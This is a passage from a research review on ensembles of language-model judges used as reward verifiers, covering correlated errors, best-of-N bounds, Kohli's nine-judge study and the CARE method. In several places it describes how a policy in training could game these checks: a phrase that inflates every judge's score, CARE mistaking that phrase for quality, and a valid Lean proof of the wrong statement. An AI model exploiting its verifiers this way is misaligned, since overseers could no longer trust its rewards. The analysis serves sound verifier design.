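
The variance also limits how much best-of-N selection can mislead. If a model writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

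√(2v · ln K)

This leaves out any constant that the judges add to the score of every answer to a prompt, because it does not affect which answer wins. If σ is 1 and K is 1,000, the limit is 3.7 for one judge, 1.2 for nine independent judges, and 2.6 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.44. At a million answers, the limit for the nine correlated judges rises to 3.7, the same as for one judge choosing among a thousand.

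The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, but this is only mildly reassuring, because the quality of the best available answer often grows just as slowly. The formula is also an upper limit. Afrin and Shihab show that it closely describes the largest error among the K answers when the errors are independent and normally distributed, but they do not show this for the winning answer's error.

More importantly, the proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. A phrase that makes every judge add 10 points could break this assumption, even if the phrase is too rare to affect the measured correlation. The result applies to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the assumption holds throughout the search, and Afrin and Shihab warn that it may fail during policy training.

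An average correlation also does not show how often all the judges fail together, a point that Afrin and Shihab credit to concurrent work by Josef Chen. Suppose two groups of three verifiers each check 100 wrong answers, and every verifier accepts 10 of them.

| Wrong answers accepted by | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one verifier | 6 | 18 |
| Exactly two verifiers | 12 | 0 |
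| All three verifiers | 0 | 4 |

If the overlaps in the first group are evenly spread, any two verifiers in either group share four false acceptances, so both groups have a correlation of 0.33 and an effective number of 1.8. But if all three verifiers must accept, the first group makes no false acceptances and the second makes four. If two of three are enough, the first makes twelve and the second still makes four. A designer therefore needs to know which mistakes overlap before choosing a rule.

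### What disagreement can't reveal

Developers might hope to detect shared errors by watching how much the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails. If the judges have no fixed differences in how they score a prompt, the expected variance of their scores for one answer is

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The judges' expected disagreement and v, the variance of the error in their average score, always add up to σ², the variance of each judge's error. With nine judges and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.89 and a v of 0.11. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.09 and v rises to 0.91. When judges are equally accurate individually, more agreement can therefore mean a less reliable average.

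They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify a shared error. If the supposed true quality of an answer is raised by some amount and every judge's error is lowered by the same amount, the scores stay the same. If three judges all give an answer 9, it may deserve 9, or it may deserve 4 and each judge overrated it by 5 points. As with the training records that Moya and colleagues studied, detecting the error requires outside information.

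Disagreement between verifiers can still expose errors that they don't all make. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, most of the answers that a group of verifiers disagreed on were wrong.

A stronger judge can provide outside information, but its own mistakes distort the measurement. If the judge rates an answer 2 points too low, every member of the ensemble appears to have overrated that answer by 2 points, as if they shared an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Such measures may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

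### Nine judges from seven companies

Judges from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, the average correlation between their errors was 0.44, the same as in the worked example, so the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

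Kohli also used three sets of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another or which explanation fits a story. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. The table compares a majority vote of the nine models with the best single model and with a simulation in which the models made their usual mistakes independently.

| Test | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent |
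|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote was worse than the best single judge on three of the four tests. A panel can still be useful, because a developer needs correct answers to find out which judge is best. But unanimity is much weaker evidence than it appears. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

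This matters for research that uses a panel as its measure of the truth. For example, the exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues measured leaves out any undeserved credit that at least one member of their reference panel also gave.

One objection is that some questions are harder or have more than one reasonable answer. The simulation allowed for difficulty by dividing the questions into groups by how much people disagreed. Three groups explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, and ten explained 13.5%. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

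Choosing models from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering also lowered it, to 1.94.

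Kohli cites a 2025 paper in which Kim and others studied more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Similar training data may be the cause, but Kohli did not test this. The nine models in Kohli's study are older than the best current ones, and newer models' mistakes may be more alike or less alike. On the three question sets, human answers were more independent than the models', with ten worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

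### Correcting for shared errors

If judges share a known bias, a better rule for combining their scores might subtract it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this without knowing the bias or the right answers. The method assumes that each judge's score depends on the true quality of an answer and on hidden features that influence several judges, such as length. It separates the way the judges' scores vary together across many answers into a few underlying factors, and treats the strongest factor as quality. It then weights each judge's score based on that factor to produce the final score.

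In a collection of scientific paper reviews, one of the other factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. This suggests that the method can find a real bias, though the correlation doesn't prove that length caused the scores.

Tests of CARE covered 12 datasets and used 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest reported improvement was a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote. On that dataset, CARE's error was only about 9% below that of a plain average, which was already much better than a majority vote. CARE's gains over the average were larger on some other datasets. The better of CARE's two versions beat every competing rule on all six datasets with numerical scores and on five of the six that required a choice.

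CARE also accepted answers with no content less often than a majority vote did. The majority vote accepted each of six such answers 44% to 67% of the time. CARE never accepted two of them, a single punctuation mark and the words "Thought process:", but still accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time.

Kohli was less successful with other rules. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote by judges with independent errors. A rule that used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit but did not run it.

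Afrin and Shihab compared CARE with five other rules for choosing answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The plain average chose a right answer for 12 problems and CARE for 11. The worst score, the penalized score and a rule based on correlations each did so for 13, and the best single reward model for 9. A difference of one problem is not meaningful evidence for any rule. The benefit of using an ensemble was clearer, since five models chose right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one, on average.

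CARE relies on the assumption that quality is the main reason judges' scores rise and fall together. This may be true of ordinary answers, but a policy in training could make it false. If the policy learns a phrase that raises every judge's score, the presence of that phrase may become the main difference between its answers, and CARE could then treat it as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

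### Ensembles in training

Nobody has yet reported whether this happens. Gupta and Joshi note that neither CARE nor the rules Kohli tested have been used in reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab's comparison went only as far as best-of-N selection, and their only training experiment had three runs, too few to show whether there was a benefit. The best evidence from training still comes from the two 2023 studies, which used simple rules and reward models of at most about 3 billion parameters.

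Newer work has tested an extreme form of ensemble in training, in which the policy answers each problem several times and the most common answer serves as the answer key. All the votes come from one model, so shared errors are likely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 37% of these answer keys were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong key and so correctly earned no reward. This protection can disappear as the policy's answers become more alike. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

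Adding a different kind of check worked much better. One group accepted the majority answer only if it came with a proof that passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the correct answer key. The result supports combining different kinds of checks, as Gaia2's verifier does with exact checks and a language model's judgement.

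A proof checker such as Lean is unlikely to share a language model's bias toward confident or long answers. But a person or program first has to translate the problem into Lean's formal language. Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful, so a policy could still earn the reward with a valid proof of the wrong statement.
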